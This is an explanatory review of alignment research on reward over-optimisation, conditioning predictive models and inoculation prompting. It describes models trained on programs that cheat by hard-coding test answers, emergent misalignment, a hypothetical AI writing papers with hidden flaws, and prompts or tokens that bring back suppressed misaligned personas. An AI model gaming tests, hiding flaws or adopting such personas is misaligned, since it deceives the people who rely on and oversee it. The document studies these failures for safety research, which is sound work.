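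Aouad and colleagues then tested how the best achievable improvement grows with M. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters for the gold scores and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its comparisons. With the smallest proxy and noise-free comparisons, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1% for reward tilting. However, the tilting results came from reweighting 8,192 existing responses per prompt, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning without training a policy.

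None of these experiments included a model trained on score labels, so they support the comparison only indirectly. Marks proposed testing it directly by repeating OpenAI's summarisation experiment with a fixed reward model and measuring how quickly a score-conditioned model learns to write summaries that the reward model gives high scores but people don't like. He expected exponential weighting to over-optimise about as much as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. He left open how a percentile target, which optimises less strongly for high reward, would compare.

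### Could the model predict an unsafe AI?

Asking for an excellent result may be risky for reasons besides a flawed scorer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the text that the world would produce, so a prompt acts as evidence about the world behind the text. Given that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, for example, a model might predict that he went home to his family, unless it also has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area.

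A model can be conditioned only on evidence that can appear in its training data, so asking for a text rated excellent selects texts with that rating, whether or not they deserve it. Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a model will predict the output of another AI system, perhaps a malign one, without the user realising it.

Bayes' rule shows how a demanding request could cause this. Suppose a model expects 1% of research papers to come from AI systems and the rest from people. If 60% of the AI papers and 30% of the human ones are competent, asking for a competent paper raises the AI share to only 2%. But if 50% of the AI papers and 0.1% of the human ones contain a breakthrough, asking for a breakthrough raises the share to 83%. If some of those AI systems are unsafe, the model may write a paper with a deliberately hidden flaw.

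Hubinger and colleagues recommend choosing conditions carefully so that the model predicts what people would write instead. They still consider this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work from language models, because prediction is a simple objective and may therefore be easier to train into a model reliably. They also count fine-tuning with a KL penalty as a form of conditioning, but are unsure whether models trained by RLHF still behave like predictors.

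Critics have since questioned whether anyone can know what a prompt leads a model to infer. If developers try many prompts and keep those with the best-looking results, they are selecting on results, as in reinforcement learning. Models also need some understanding that they are AIs, which makes it harder to have them predict only human authors. If careful conditioning gets less out of a model than other training does, developers would need a larger and riskier model to do the same work. Defenders answer that larger models are coming anyway, so it is worth learning how predictive models fail.

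### Labels for bad behaviour

Training on labelled results teaches a model to produce bad results on request, as Luo and colleagues' feedback-conditional model did when told to expect harsh criticism. A company that runs such a model on its own servers can block the bad label, but it loses that control if it releases the weights.

However, naming a bad trait during training can also keep the model from showing it in ordinary use. Two papers published in October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on training data that mixes wanted and unwanted traits. Developers fine-tune the model as usual, but on examples with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait. They leave the instruction out when people use the model.

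In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Trained without the instruction, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the instruction to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

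They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour for three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. An irrelevant instruction did not have this effect.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 80% with it. The loss from the choice of language then falls from 4.6 to 0.2, so training puts much less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

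In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Qwen-2-7B on Python programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. They added an inoculation instruction to the training prompts, telling the model to write code that passes that test and fails on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before, even though every training example was a cheat.

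Instructions that drew out the unwanted trait more strongly before training generally worked better as inoculations. Wichers and colleagues found a correlation of between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they examined. In the fifth, no instruction made the untrained model cheat, so this way of choosing an instruction failed. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) similarly reports that instructions to behave harmfully often have little effect, possibly because the model refuses them, and that asking it to play a villain worked better.

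Both 2025 papers used supervised fine-tuning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirmed that inoculation also reduces misalignment when a model learns to cheat through reinforcement learning. Training the model beforehand on documents intended to change its beliefs about cheating did not prevent the misalignment.

### When inoculated behaviour comes back

Inoculation makes a trait less common by default, but prompts can still bring it out. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model then gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to prompts in a particular format. Training with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs when the model was tested without an instruction. Restoring the instruction made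 the model claim to be Hitler almost every time. Some models did so quite often even when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

Part of the problem may come from training on text that another model wrote. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on deliberately wrong trivia answers, then repeated the inoculation instruction and measured how often the models gave misaligned replies to other questions. GPT-4.1 did so 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% of the time after training on its own. In the second case, similar or opposite instructions no longer caused misalignment. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. This matters in practice because, according to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models.

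A special token might seem safer than an ordinary instruction, because users are unlikely to type anything like it by accident and developers can stop the model from generating it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token. They then fine-tuned it to give risky advice with this token in the prompt, and tested it without the token:

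| Model and prompt | Risky advice | Other misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No quarantine documents, neutral prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Quarantine documents, neutral prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Same model, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Same model, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Same model, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The documents more than halved misalignment under a neutral prompt, but ordinary words with a similar meaning undid much of the benefit. Overall, the method did no better than inoculation with a plain instruction. Increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the method less effective. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model learned more from the examples of misbehaving AIs than from the statement that such behaviour belongs in quarantine.

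You can't fully tell from a prompt's wording whether it will bring the trait back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal state just before its reply with its state under the inoculation prompt. Similarity between the two states predicted the trait's return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. However, the results cover only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models and don't establish that the similar state causes the trait to return.

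Developers can try to make the trigger narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. The other examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements or instructions to do the opposite, so the model trains on good behaviour after many prompts that might otherwise become triggers.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead labels training examples by the strength of the evaluation behind them. The model is meant to learn how behaviour changes as evaluation improves, so that developers can ask for behaviour suited to stronger oversight than they had during training. The evidence so far is two small experiments that tested whether such labels can steer a model at all.
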